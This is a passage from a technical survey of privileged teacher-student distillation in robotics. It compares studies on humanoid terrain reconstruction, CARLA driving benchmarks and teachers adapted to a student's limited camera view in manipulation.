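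A teacher's score in its own environment is therefore a poor guide to which teacher to distil. Adding motor noise is a simple way to fit a teacher to its student, and Song and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Ground that the robot must see

Wang and colleagues point out that blind controllers react only after the terrain has affected the robot's feet or body. This is good enough for mud or a low step. But a robot crossing stepping stones has to choose where to put its foot before the foot lands, because it will fall if it detects a gap only by touch.

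Teachers for such terrain usually receive a height map, a grid of exact ground heights around the robot. The student has a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is visible in each direction. Many systems add terrain reconstruction, in which a network estimates the height map from recent depth images and joint readings, and the student acts on the estimate. The student in Rapid Motor Adaptation also estimates the hidden information before deciding what to do. In *Learning by cheating*, rebuilding the teacher's map had worked poorly for the driving student because small errors in the map led to bad decisions.

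*SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in humanoid walking. It compared three students trained with the same teacher, training budget and imitation method but different terrain reconstructors. The first reconstructor, modelled on an earlier system called START, compressed the depth images into a shared summary and decoded the whole map from it. The second followed the earlier *DPL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2025), which uses the robot's own movements to select the relevant parts of the images. The third, a new design, gave each of the map's 512 cells its own query, so that the network could search the images separately for evidence about each 5 cm square of ground.

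The researchers tested every student in 100 simulated runs on each type of terrain at almost the highest difficulty, where the stones were about 20 cm wide and 30 cm apart:

| Terrain reconstructor | Average height error, all terrains | Height error on stepping stones | Stepping stones crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| START-style | 7.6 cm | 14.8 cm | 3% |
| DPL-style | 9.3 cm | 12.8 cm | 0% |
| One query per cell | 2.3 cm | 5.9 cm | 96% |

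The earlier designs still averaged about 75% success over all terrains, so they had learned to walk. They also finished staircases, where the treads are wide enough to support a misplaced foot, unlike a 20 cm stone. But they did so less cleanly. On stairs with 35 cm treads, the simulator's stumbling penalty was about 7 times as high for the START-style student as for the new one, and more than 10 times as high for the DPL-style student.

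Blurred maps are another result of averaging. Suppose that, given an image, one cell is equally likely to be the top of a stone or a hole one metre deep. A network that minimises squared error will predict ground half a metre down, a height that occurs in neither case. *DPL* notes that first-pass maps often have blurred edges, and adds a second network, trained on absolute error, to sharpen them.

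But missing information cannot explain most of the failures on the stones. The best student crossed them in 96% of runs using only a depth camera and joint readings, so the images must have contained nearly everything it needed. The earlier reconstructors lost details that the camera had recorded. This resembles an imitation gap, since in both cases the student can't reproduce the teacher's foothold, but a better network closed most of the difference here, which it could not have done in Poisoned Doors.

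The comparison probably exaggerates the new design's advantage. *SOLO* built and trained all three versions itself, and the original *DPL* experiments did not include stepping stones. Each reconstructor also learned from the places its own student reached, so a student that fell at the first stone would have collected fewer useful images of the later ones. In a separate test, *SOLO* trained all three designs on identical recordings, and the new design was still better, but by a much smaller margin. Its average error was 3.0 cm, against about 4.3 cm for each of the others, and its error on the hardest stones was 10.4 cm, against about 13 cm.

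Another test suggests that the earlier reconstructors had also learned a shortcut. All the training scenes were 8 metres long. When Sun and colleagues tested the designs on descending stairs in 10-metre scenes, the START-style error rose from 8 to 26 cm and the DPL-style error from 12 to 27 cm, while the new design's error rose from 2 to 4 cm. The two older designs had apparently fitted their maps to the size of the training scenes. They could not have inherited this shortcut from the teacher, which received the true map instead of reconstructing one.

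On a real humanoid, the *SOLO* student crossed stepping stones in nine of ten trials and succeeded in all 60 trials on six other kinds of terrain. It also walked a 1.5 km outdoor route with stairs, slopes and grass in a single run.

### Two errors of the same size

Sun and colleagues' second diagnosis concerns the imitation loss. Standard distillation penalises the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's in the current state. Suppose the teacher would step on the centre of a stone. Missing by 3 cm in one direction keeps the student's foot safely on the stone, but missing by 3 cm in another leaves its heel over the edge. If the two actions differ equally from the teacher's, the loss is the same, although only the second leads to a fall.

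DAgger doesn't remove this problem, because it treats each situation as a separate example and never traces a later difficulty back to the step that caused it.

The remedy in *SOLO* keeps the usual imitation loss and adds a penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning:

r′_t = r_t − β ℓ_{t+1}.

Here r_t is the ordinary reward for walking, ℓ_{t+1} is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions in the next state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, an action is also partly penalized for disagreements several steps later. This discourages the student from entering situations where it can't match the teacher.

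To test the new penalty separately from the camera, the researchers gave students the teacher's true height map and let them advance through increasingly difficult terrain. Students trained with the penalty reached an average level of about 5.5, the highest the test allowed. Those trained with the ordinary imitation loss plus reinforcement learning levelled off at about 5.1, and those trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed below 5.0. In a smaller experiment with reconstructed maps and three repetitions, the penalty raised success on the hardest stepping stones from 73% to 79% but made little difference on easy and medium terrain. The penalty helped much less than the sharper maps did.

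Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning should contribute at this stage. In *Distillation-PPO*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that a student trained only by imitation can at best approach its teacher and inherits the teacher's mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so they train on the imitation loss and the reward together. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried such a mixture for a humanoid that learned from four terrain-specific teachers, and it did worse than DAgger alone on every type of terrain. They found that the reward changed the network in unrelated ways on different terrains, while the changes from imitation had more in common. They did not try to correct this interference, so their result does not rule out a mixture that works.

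### Which of the teacher's skills degrade

Precise footholds degrade first. The *RPL* experiments show this especially well, because the researchers varied the number of cameras while keeping the teachers fixed. Level 6 was the highest difficulty. The first two rows are for walking forwards and backwards, and the other four for walking in any direction:

| Controller | Slopes | Stairs up | Stairs down | Stepping stones |
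|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, forwards and backwards | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Student with one downward camera | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Teachers, any direction | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Student with one downward camera | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Student with front and back cameras | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Student with four cameras | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

On slopes and stairs, students with any set of cameras did almost exactly as well as their teachers. On stepping stones, a student with front and back cameras matched its teacher as long as it only walked forwards and backwards. When it also had to walk sideways, four cameras were hardly better than two and the student remained a full level below the teacher, so incomplete camera coverage explains only part of the loss.

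Robots in real trials failed in the same places. The robot completed the whole course, which included slopes, stairs and stepping stones, in six of ten attempts. Two attempts ended when a foot landed near the edge of a stone, one when a foot landed near the side of the staircase, and one when the load it carried swung. The robot's foot is 21 cm long and the stones were 25 cm wide, which leaves 2 cm at each end. In the *DPL* experiments, delays and errors in the depth readings also led to misplaced feet. The robot stumbled eight times on a flight of ten steps, and four times after the researchers trained the student further on its own reconstructed maps.

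Judging distance before a jump is also harder without the hidden information. In *Beyond Egocentric Limits*, Rahem and Suleiman (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross gaps, hurdles and steps. The student completed 61% of courses with only its onboard camera and 90% with a second camera above it, as if on a drone. In one failure that the researchers examined closely, the student with only the onboard camera misjudged a gap, took off too early and fell short.

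The student with the second view also came to depend on it. When the overhead camera cut out, its success rate fell below 30%, far worse than a student that had never had the camera. Students trained with such interruptions completed 64% of courses with the overhead camera off the whole time. An extra source of information can therefore become a shortcut if it is always available in training.

Engineers add random noise to the height map in training because a real robot's map is never exact. *Distillation-PPO* reports that with too much noise, a policy may deal with terrain by bumping into it instead of relying on its map. The student then walks like a blind robot instead of like its teacher. Both ways of walking may get the robot over a low step, so a success rate on easy terrain could hide the change.

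The imitation loss can hide such changes too. *RPL* trained one version of its student without two techniques that prepare it for unfamiliar views. One technique randomly covers the sides of the depth images, and the other gives less weight to cameras that face away from the direction of travel. Versions with and without these techniques ended training with similar losses, but on a simulated course the complete version succeeded in all 20 runs and the version without them failed in all 20. One student without the first technique fell on stairs narrower than those in training. Another, without the second, fell while walking down stairs because its rear camera still showed stepping stones. These students had matched their teachers' actions in training by relying partly on views that were irrelevant to the next step.

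Finally, a student can learn from its teacher how to act when sight fails only if the teacher has practised it. The teachers in *PROOF* read a height map that never disappears, even mid-jump. Their student estimated its uncertainty about the terrain, and this uncertainty rose sharply when the student was above a gap, because the edge had left the camera's view. To prepare for worse interruptions, Wang and colleagues hid the map from the teacher at random during training, so that the teacher also learned to walk by feel.

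They then blocked or corrupted the student's depth images on rough ground, slopes and stairs. The full system succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs, depending on the terrain. A simpler student, which learned from the same kind of teacher but could not detect bad images, succeeded in 73% to 96%. A student whose teacher had always had its map never succeeded, although this student had the same joint sensors as the others.

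## What fails to transfer in autonomous driving?

A walking robot can sense friction and load through its joints, but a car's motion doesn't reveal a pedestrian behind a parked van. Driving students that learn from a teacher that sees the whole scene score well below it, especially on long routes. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) narrowed this gap by making the teacher drive more as if it had the student's sensors, although the teacher itself scored no better than before. The new teacher also drove more cautiously, so reducing its information advantage may explain only part of the gain.

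### How CARLA scores a drive

Most of the evidence comes from CARLA, an open-source simulator (Dosovitskiy, Ros et al., 2017) in which researchers can choose the car's sensors and the weather. They usually test a policy in closed loop, where it drives the car and its actions affect what it observes next. Open-loop testing only compares the policy's actions with the teacher's in recorded situations. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) points out that a small error on recordings does not show that a policy can drive.

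The usual measure is the Driving Score. For each route, it is

DS = RC × ∏ⱼ pⱼ^(nⱼ),

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and pⱼ is the penalty for that type. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, list the official penalties: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for ignoring a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8. The benchmark then averages the scores of all routes.

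*BLUE* (2026) notes that infractions lower the score more on long routes because the penalties multiply. A car that runs one red light per kilometre keeps 49% of its score over 2 km, but only 1.4% over 12 km. It would score higher on the longer route, 8.6, if it stopped after 2.8 km. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues described this flaw in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) and exploited it by making their entry in a CARLA competition stop after 1.5 km. They also proposed a normalized score that counts infractions per kilometre, which removes the incentive to stop.

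Three benchmarks matter here:

| Benchmark | Routes | Length of each route | Test towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 | about 150 m, with one dangerous situation | seen in training |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | 1 to 2 km | seen in training |
| Town13 validation | 20 | 12.4 km on average, with about 100 situations | not seen in training |

### Better teachers, then a plateau

At first, the teachers themselves were weak. CARLA's hand-written autopilots often ran red lights because they waited so long at junctions that they missed the green. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with Roach, a teacher that learned by reinforcement learning from an exact bird's-eye map. In dense traffic, in the town and weather reserved for testing students, Roach scored 90, while the paper's own improved autopilot scored 70.

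They then trained camera students with DAgger and tested them in somewhat lighter traffic. The autopilot's student scored 43, and a student trained by the same method on Roach scored 66. Part of the difference came from a simulator fault that drew puddles incorrectly. The puddles' reflections repeatedly stopped the autopilot's student but affected Roach's student much less. The teachers' success rates were a poor guide to how well their students would drive, since the autopilot completed 91% of routes and Roach 95%, while their students completed 31% and 57%.

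Zhang and colleagues raised the score to 88 by training the student to imitate not just single actions but also Roach's action probabilities and internal features, the numbers that Roach's network computes just before choosing an action. Roach's features depend on the planned route, which its map shows, so a student that received only a camera image and its speed did worse when it had to copy them. When the researchers also gave it the navigation command, copying the features produced the best student in the test.

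The next important teacher was PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for a newer version of the CARLA competition with 38 more complex kinds of situation. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. It plans an exact path on the simulator's map, and shifts the path sideways where an obstacle requires it.
2. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds if they keep doing what they are doing.
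3. It chooses a speed that keeps a suitable distance from whatever is ahead.
4. It simulates its own movement at that speed, and brakes if it would collide with anyone.

These calculations use the true position and motion of other road users, whether or not a camera could see them.

Zimmerlin and colleagues trained a student on PDM-Lite's driving and scored 84 on Bench2Drive, where the best earlier student had scored 64. They credit the better teacher for part of the gain. But PDM-Lite scored 97, and later students made little further progress. In March 2026, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* reported a score of 87 for another student of the same teacher. The gap between teacher and student was much larger on the longer routes of Longest6 v2, where Nguyen and colleagues measured 73 for PDM-Lite and 23 for Zimmerlin and colleagues'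 student.

### Which inputs a privileged driver depends on

Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023), in *Privileged to Predicted*, investigated which parts of the simulator's state Roach needed. They changed one part of its map at a time and, in most cases, trained a new driver by reinforcement learning on the result. Their Driving Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Change to Roach's map | Driving Score |
|---|---|
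| None | 0.78 |
| Roads and lane markings removed | 0.87 |
| Roads and lane markings predicted from cameras, without retraining | 0.73 |
| Exact stopping zones replaced with a true "stop now" signal | 0.75 |
| The same signal, predicted from a camera | 0.66 |
| Exact route replaced with a predicted route | 0.48 |
| Exact route replaced with a blurred marker at the next waypoint | 0.02 |

The exact route mattered most. Without it, the driver completed about 3% of each route, even though it had a perfect map of the roads. The driver did not need to see the roads when it had the exact route, because the route already showed where to drive. Removing the roads appeared to improve scores, but this is uncertain because scores varied widely between the three runs. The result for the predicted route comes from a single run with twice the usual training.

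The form of the information also mattered. When Özsüer and colleagues supplied the stop signal as one extra number alongside the speed and steering readings, the driver scored below 0.05. The same signal worked well when it filled a whole layer of the map. They suspect the driver largely ignored the separate readings.

These experiments show what a driver needs to learn from reward, which may differ from what a student fails to learn by imitation. They also do not test the hidden facts that matter most in the parked-van example. Özsüer and colleagues kept the true positions of vehicles and pedestrians throughout because their camera-based model could hardly locate pedestrians on the map.

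### Hidden pedestrians and exact speeds

Nguyen and colleagues examined cases in which the teacher reacts to something outside the student's view, which they call visibility asymmetry. For example, the teacher PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, but the student's recording shows a car braking on what looks like a clear street.

The averaging result implies that the student should learn a mixture of braking and driving on for all streets that look like this one. Such mixtures are not always harmful. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that nearly all leading CARLA students relied on averaging different predictions of the car's future position to slow down. But slowing slightly may not be enough when a pedestrian steps out.

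The teacher's early braking also leaves gaps in the recordings. By the time a pedestrian becomes visible, the teacher has already slowed down, so the student sees few examples of braking hard for someone who has just appeared. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a student that hit a pedestrian at night, a few frames after its headlights revealed them. The teacher would have braked earlier, so they think the student had never learned to brake that late. DAgger could supply the missing examples.

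Uncertainty asymmetry arises when the student can see a hazard but can't measure it as precisely as the teacher. Suppose a car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle 60 metres away, and the turn takes 3.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the other vehicle arrives after 4 seconds, and the turn is just possible. At 18 metres per second, it arrives after 3.3 seconds and the cars collide. A teacher with exact speeds can turn in the first case and wait in the second. If the student can't tell the two speeds apart, it should wait in both, but it learns from the teacher's recorded driving to turn some of the time.

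### A teacher that drives by the student's sensors

To reduce both asymmetries, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the part of PDM-Lite that chooses the car's speed. The main changes were:

| Situation | PDM-Lite | Revised teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Road users outside the student's camera view | reacts to them | ignores them |
| Pedestrians | brakes if it predicts a collision | stops once enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible |
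| Emergency vehicles | often just slows slightly to let them pass | stops completely once the sensors show them clearly |
| Traffic lights | may stop too close to see the light | uses only lights in view, and stops further back where necessary |
| Speed limits | follows the posted limit | also drives no faster than the second-fastest vehicle nearby |
| Rain, fog or darkness | keeps its usual speed | slows down |
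| Junctions with a blocked view, and streets full of parked cars | keeps its usual speed | slows down |
| Turns across other traffic | checks for collisions using vehicles' true sizes | doubles their length, width and height in the check |

They recorded the same amount of driving with each teacher, in the same places, and trained the same student network on each set of recordings. The scores for students are averages over three training runs:

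| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the revised teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| PDM-Lite | 73 | 97.0 |
| Revised teacher | 73 | 96.8 |

The new teacher closed about 23% of the gap between student and teacher on the long routes and about 10% on the short ones. The gain on Longest6 v2 is larger than the variation between training runs. The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points with the old teacher. For the new teacher, the main paper reports a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the supplement reports 3.5.

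### How much of the gain comes from hidden information?

The experiment shows that two teachers with almost equal scores can produce very different students. It is weaker evidence that hidden information caused the difference, because Nguyen and colleagues made all the changes to the teacher at once. Their results do not separate the effects of visibility, uncertainty and caution.

Some of the changes remove information from the teacher's decisions, for example by making it ignore road users the cameras can't see. Others, such as slowing down in fog, only make the teacher more careful. A student that copies slower driving has more time to notice a hazard or correct a mistake, regardless of what its teacher could see.

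The supplement argues that the teacher did not become overly conservative, and gives the largest total reduction in its target speed as 1.75 metres per second, or about 6 km/h. That figure cannot cover every change, because the supplement also lists a cut in the top speed at urban junctions from 17.8 to 7 metres per second. The minimum distance from bicycles rose from 1 metre to 6. The teacher's results also suggest greater caution. On Longest6 v2, it completed 93% of the average route, while PDM-Lite completed 100%. Both scored 73, so the revised teacher must have lost less to penalties.

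Two teachers that Nguyen and colleagues did not test would help settle the question. One would drive as slowly as the revised teacher but still react to hidden pedestrians. The other would keep PDM-Lite's speeds and distances but ignore hidden pedestrians. If hidden information is the main cause, the second teacher should produce the better student.

An earlier experiment by Zimmerlin and colleagues suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. They adjusted PDM-Lite to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was by then in plain view. This made the teacher less cautious, if anything, and did not change how often it hit pedestrians, but its students hit about a quarter as many as before. The researchers attribute the improvement to the pedestrian being visible directly in front of the car, which gave the students a clear signal to learn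 from.

The adjusted teacher still knew where hidden pedestrians were, so the benefit came from acting when the student could see the reason. This result supports the idea behind *LEAD*, but only for one kind of hazard. It is also unclear whether the students improved because the labels conflicted less or because the recordings now contained more late braking.

The same doubt applies to the revised teacher. According to the *LEAD* project page, giving the teacher less information has a useful side effect. The teacher sometimes pulls into an unsafe gap, as a student would, and then has to recover, so its recordings include some of the recoveries that behaviour cloning usually lacks. Even a clean test of hidden information would therefore combine two effects, fewer contradictions and better coverage of mistakes.

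### The gap that remains

Nguyen and colleagues made several further improvements, mostly to the student and its training data. Each row below includes the changes above it:

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original student and teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Revised teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Better navigation input | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Radar | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger and more varied dataset, smaller vision network | 50.0 | 94.0 |
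| Tuned steering controller | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| Larger vision network again | 62.9 | 95.3 |

The revised teacher accounts for 11.5 of the 40 points gained on Longest6 v2, and for just over 1 of the 12 gained on Bench2Drive. These shares might have differed if the researchers had made the changes in another order. The improvement from the controller may be specific to the benchmark, because the researchers tuned the controller on a route in one of the six test towns.

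In the main paper, the final student scored 62 on Longest6 v2, while its teacher scored 73. On Bench2Drive, their Driving Scores were less than two points apart, but the student completed only 87% of routes without an infraction, compared with the teacher's 97%. The Driving Score understates this difference because a route with one collision can still earn 60 points.

The gap was widest in Town13, which the student had not seen in training. The student's normalized score there was 4.0, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Adding Town13 to the training data raised the student's score to 14.7, so unfamiliar surroundings explain only about a fifth of the gap. The scoring is also severe, since one collision with a vehicle per kilometre multiplies the normalized score by 0.12.

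Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of behaviour cloning, such as compounding errors, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as remedies. This explanation is plausible, but low scores on long routes don't establish it, because penalties multiply even when errors are independent. Zimmerlin and colleagues tested PDM-Lite on short routes with one Town13-type situation each, and it scored 99. Over 100 independent situations, that would give a score of about 37 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). PDM-Lite scored 40 on the full-length routes. Their student averaged 85 on the short routes, and the same calculation gives it a score of practically zero over 100 situations.

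The revised teacher may still act on information the student lacks. Nguyen and colleagues changed only how it chooses its speed, and it still uses the simulator's exact map and positions to plan its path around obstacles.

Reinforcement learning has since produced a large gain for another student. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) first trained a driving model by imitation, then froze its vision and language networks and used reinforcement learning to train small corrections to its planned path and speed. Its score on Longest6 v2 rose from 18.4 to 39.9, and the share of routes it completed successfully rose from zero to 25%.

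Shi and colleagues claim record results, but their tables omit *LEAD*, whose student scored higher on both Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive. The comparison is rough because their model used a single front camera, whereas the best *LEAD* student also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. With only cameras, covering every direction, the *LEAD* student scored 43. The two groups' tests may also differ, since an earlier model, SimLingo, scored 22 in one and 13 in the other.

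The improvement within *CLEAR* could mean that behaviour cloning had limited the students, but it could also reflect an imitation gap, because reinforcement learning addresses both problems. It lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes, and it rewards good driving instead of agreement with a teacher. A DAgger student trained on the revised teacher would better distinguish the two explanations, since DAgger does not close an imitation gap.

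Tests of giving way show how hard it is to separate these causes. The final *LEAD* student passed 40% of them, the same as the original student, while PDM-Lite passed 90%. Missing information probably contributes to this gap. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the original student failed to yield to emergency vehicles approaching from behind because it had no rear camera and could not distinguish them from other traffic by lidar alone. The best *LEAD* student had no rear camera either. But the model in *CLEAR* saw only the road ahead, and a version of it passed 69% of the same tests after reinforcement learning. SimLingo, the imitation-trained model on which Shi and colleagues based their design, passed 53%. A student that cannot see behind it can therefore learn at least some of the missing skill.

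## What fails to transfer in manipulation and when a robot must move to see?

In manipulation, the robot's own movements often determine what its cameras record, whereas a car's cameras face the road whatever its driver does. Fingers cover the object they are turning, and an arm reaching for a drawer can block the view of the handle. A robot that relies on cameras therefore has to make some movements to see better. A teacher that reads every object's position from the simulator has no need for these movements, so its demonstrations give a student few examples to copy.

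### Why an all-seeing teacher never looks around

An information-gathering action is one that an agent takes to learn something. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. Active perception only moves a sensor, for example when a robot turns its camera towards a shelf. Interactive perception also changes the world, for example when the robot lifts a cloth to see what is under it or squeezes an object to learn how soft it is.

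Suppose that looking takes one step, costs a small amount of reward c, and changes nothing except what the robot knows. A teacher that reads the full state s already has everything the look would reveal. If V(s) is the most reward it can still earn, looking first leaves it with at most γV(s) − c, where γ is the discount factor. When V(s) is positive, that is always less than V(s), so a well-trained teacher gives looking a probability of zero in every state. By the averaging formula, the student's best imitation is then

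π_S(look | o) = E[ π_T(look | s) | f(s) = o ] = 0.

The student learns an average of the teacher's actions, so if the teacher never looks, the student won't learn to look, however training weights the states. DAgger doesn't help, because the teacher has no more reason to look in the states that a lost student reaches. The student in the parked-van example will at least brake sometimes, but this one, like the imitator in the lighthouse corridor, will never look.

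A student trained by reinforcement learning on its own observations could learn to look, since its later rewards depend on looking. According to *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, this takes too many attempts to be practical.

A teacher may still make some movements that improve a camera's view. If a movement neither helps nor hinders the task, such as turning a drone while it flies, the teacher's choice is arbitrary and may help the student by chance. If a movement also advances the task, such as pushing clutter off a buried object, the teacher will make it for that reason.

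### A teacher that pays for being hard to imitate

In the driving experiments, engineers rewrote the teacher by hand to suit the student's sensors. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, automated this by training the teacher and student together. They started from the bound on lost reward that Xu, Li and Yu proved, which shrinks as the two policies come to agree. Instead of only changing the student to reduce the disagreement, they also changed the teacher, whose objective became

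E[ r(s, a) − D_KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ π_S(· | s)) ].

Here r is the ordinary task reward, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average is over the states the teacher visits. In practice, the researchers multiplied the divergence by a weight they chose for each task.

The teacher can improve this objective by changing which states it visits or how it acts in them. Training therefore uses the divergence twice, as a penalty on the reward and as a term in the teacher's training loss. The penalty, like the one that *SOLO* applied to its student, lets the teacher learn to turn a camera before the student needs the view. The loss term pulls the teacher's action in each state directly towards the student's.

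To avoid rendering an image at every step, Messikommer and colleagues added a third network, the proxy student, which reads the teacher's inputs and predicts what the student would do. Training repeats three phases:

1. The teacher acts in many simulations at once and pays the penalty for disagreeing with the proxy. The simulator renders images in only some of them, 128 out of 4,096 in the drawer task.
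2. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher, with the divergence added to its loss.
3. On the states that have images, the student learns to match the teacher's internal features, and the proxy learns to match the student's. The teacher stays fixed in this alignment step.

All three networks share a final layer, the action decoder, which turns features into actions and learns only from the task reward. The student therefore has to learn which features to give the decoder, much as the student in Rapid Motor Adaptation learned to estimate a missing input.

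For continuous actions, the policies output a mean action μ and share the same covariance Σ, so the divergence reduces to

½ (μ_T − μ_S)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_T − μ_S).

With one action dimension, a difference of 0.1 results in a penalty of 0.5 if the teacher's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.125 if it is 0.2. A teacher can therefore lower its penalty by acting more randomly where the student's actions differ from its own. Messikommer and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the extra randomness helps the teacher find behaviour that the student can copy.

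### The maze, the drone and the drawer

The first test was a grid with a maze in the middle, where a safe path ran through lava. The teacher could tell path from lava, but the student could tell only that a cell was not empty. Ordinary teachers took the path, which earned half a point for each new cell, and their students failed to follow under both behaviour cloning and DAgger. The adapted teacher gave up those points and walked around the maze along its empty border, and its student reached the goal in every test run. This teacher had learned to avoid the maze, since nothing the student could do there would have revealed which cells were safe.

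In the other two tasks, the student could obtain the missing information if the robot moved in the right way. In one, a simulated drone had to follow a velocity command that would take it into one of four pillars unless it swerved. The teacher received the drone's distance from each pillar, while the student had a forward-facing camera with a limited field of view. A drone can fly one way while facing another, so an ordinary teacher could avoid a pillar without turning the drone to face it. In the other, a robot arm had to pull a drawer open. The teacher received the handle's position relative to the gripper, and the student received an image from a camera close to the arm. The researchers chose the arm's starting position so that an ordinary teacher would consistently block this camera.

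Every teacher succeeded in over 98% of drone flights and opened the drawer every time. Their students did much worse:

| How the student learned | Drone success | Drawer success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best of three other published methods | 35% | 63% |
| Joint training, teacher not adapted | 38% | 61% |
| Joint training, teacher adapted | 46% | 88% |

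These figures come from the paper's tables. For the drawer task, the text reports a lower result for the adapted teacher's student (77%) and higher ones for cloning and DAgger, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Most of the drone student's improvement over DAgger came before the teacher adapted. Messikommer and colleagues credit the shared decoder for much of the same improvement in the drawer task. Adapting the teacher added only 8 points in the drone task, which could be chance, given three training runs per method and a standard deviation of 11 points without adaptation. In the drawer task it added 27 points over five runs, which is less likely to be chance.

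The camera angles are better evidence that the drone's behaviour changed. The average angle between the camera and the direction of flight was 79 degrees with DAgger, close to the 90 degrees that a random heading would give. It was 63 degrees with joint training alone and 32 degrees with an adapted teacher. The number of pillars that came into view rose from 2.6 to 3.5 out of four. The drone had no explicit reward for looking ahead. More than half of the flights still failed, so seeing the pillars was not enough, and the student may also have had trouble judging distance from an image.

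The adapted drawer teachers found more than one way to keep the handle visible. One learned to grasp it from above, and another lowered the first two segments of its arm out of the camera's line of sight. Adapting to a student doesn't always lower the teacher's performance. These teachers earned more reward than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they no longer relied on several attempts to grab the handle.

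Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that pulling the teacher's actions towards the student's mattered more than the penalty. The student succeeded 74% of the time with only the pull and 47% with only the penalty, and the penalty-only results varied widely between runs. The strength of the penalty mattered less, and the weakest penalty tested gave the highest success rate, 95%.

Students with unadapted teachers still succeeded 61% of the time, even though the arm often blocked their view. Messikommer and colleagues think that these students relied little on the image and memorised motions that worked because the cabinet's position varied by only 30 cm in one direction and 20 cm in the other. If so, the students had found a shortcut of their own, and it would fail if the cabinet were placed further away.

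### Other ways to make the teacher look

Engineers can also design the teacher's reward to suit the student's camera. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. The teacher received the positions of the objects and tables, the forces on its fingertips and the current stage of the task. The student received a colour image and readings from its own body, excluding those from its finger joints, and had to infer the rest.

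The teacher didn't need to see anything, but its reward taught it to move so that the object stayed in front of the student's camera. While the robot approached an object, a term named "Object in view" penalised it if either hand moved sideways into line with the object. The robot received a much larger penalty if it faced away from the object.

The student did almost as well on a real robot as the teacher did in simulation, completing 54 of 59 consecutive cycles (92%) compared with the teacher's success rate of nearly 95%. A human expert operating the robot remotely succeeded every time, and a novice 73% of the time. Xue and colleagues did not test the teacher without the viewing term, so we don't know how much that term contributed. They did find that students given a history of observations consistently beat a student given only the latest one, and that pure behaviour cloning produced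 a brittle student that could not correct its mistakes. The final student learned half from the teacher's runs and half from its own.

A third approach restricts what the teacher can see. In *EgoPush* (2026), a small wheeled robot pushes boxes into a pattern around a fixed one, guided by its onboard camera. Its teacher observes objects only when the student could also see them, so the teacher must turn towards an object to learn where it is. The student copied this closely, keeping objects in view 90% of the time compared with the teacher's 91%. A comparison policy called ACT kept only about half of the teacher's advantage over a robot facing in random directions. In 60 real trials, the student circled to keep the fixed box in view before making contact, and placed objects within 4 cm on average.

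In *EgoPush*, the teacher itself needs the information, so it looks and can demonstrate a full sequence of looking and then acting. The teachers in *Student-Informed Teacher Training* still have full information, and they change their behaviour only to the extent that this helps the student match them. Their students also acted on one image at a time, so a look could help only while the pillar or handle was still in view. The paper has therefore not yet shown that its method can teach a robot to look first and remember what it saw.

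### Turning an object in the hand

Turning an object with the fingers was an early test of privileged teachers in manipulation. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021) trained a simulated hand to turn more than 2,000 objects to a requested orientation. The teacher received the positions and velocities of the joints, fingertips and object. One student received only the joint positions, the object's position and the remaining rotation. Neither received the object's shape, which was unnecessary for most objects.

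Losing the velocities lowered success only from 96% to 92% on one set of objects and left it at about 80% on another. The student had a memory, so it could work out speeds from earlier positions. When the researchers varied the physics and added noise to the readings, the student fell about 8 percentage points behind its teacher on the first set and 6 on the second.

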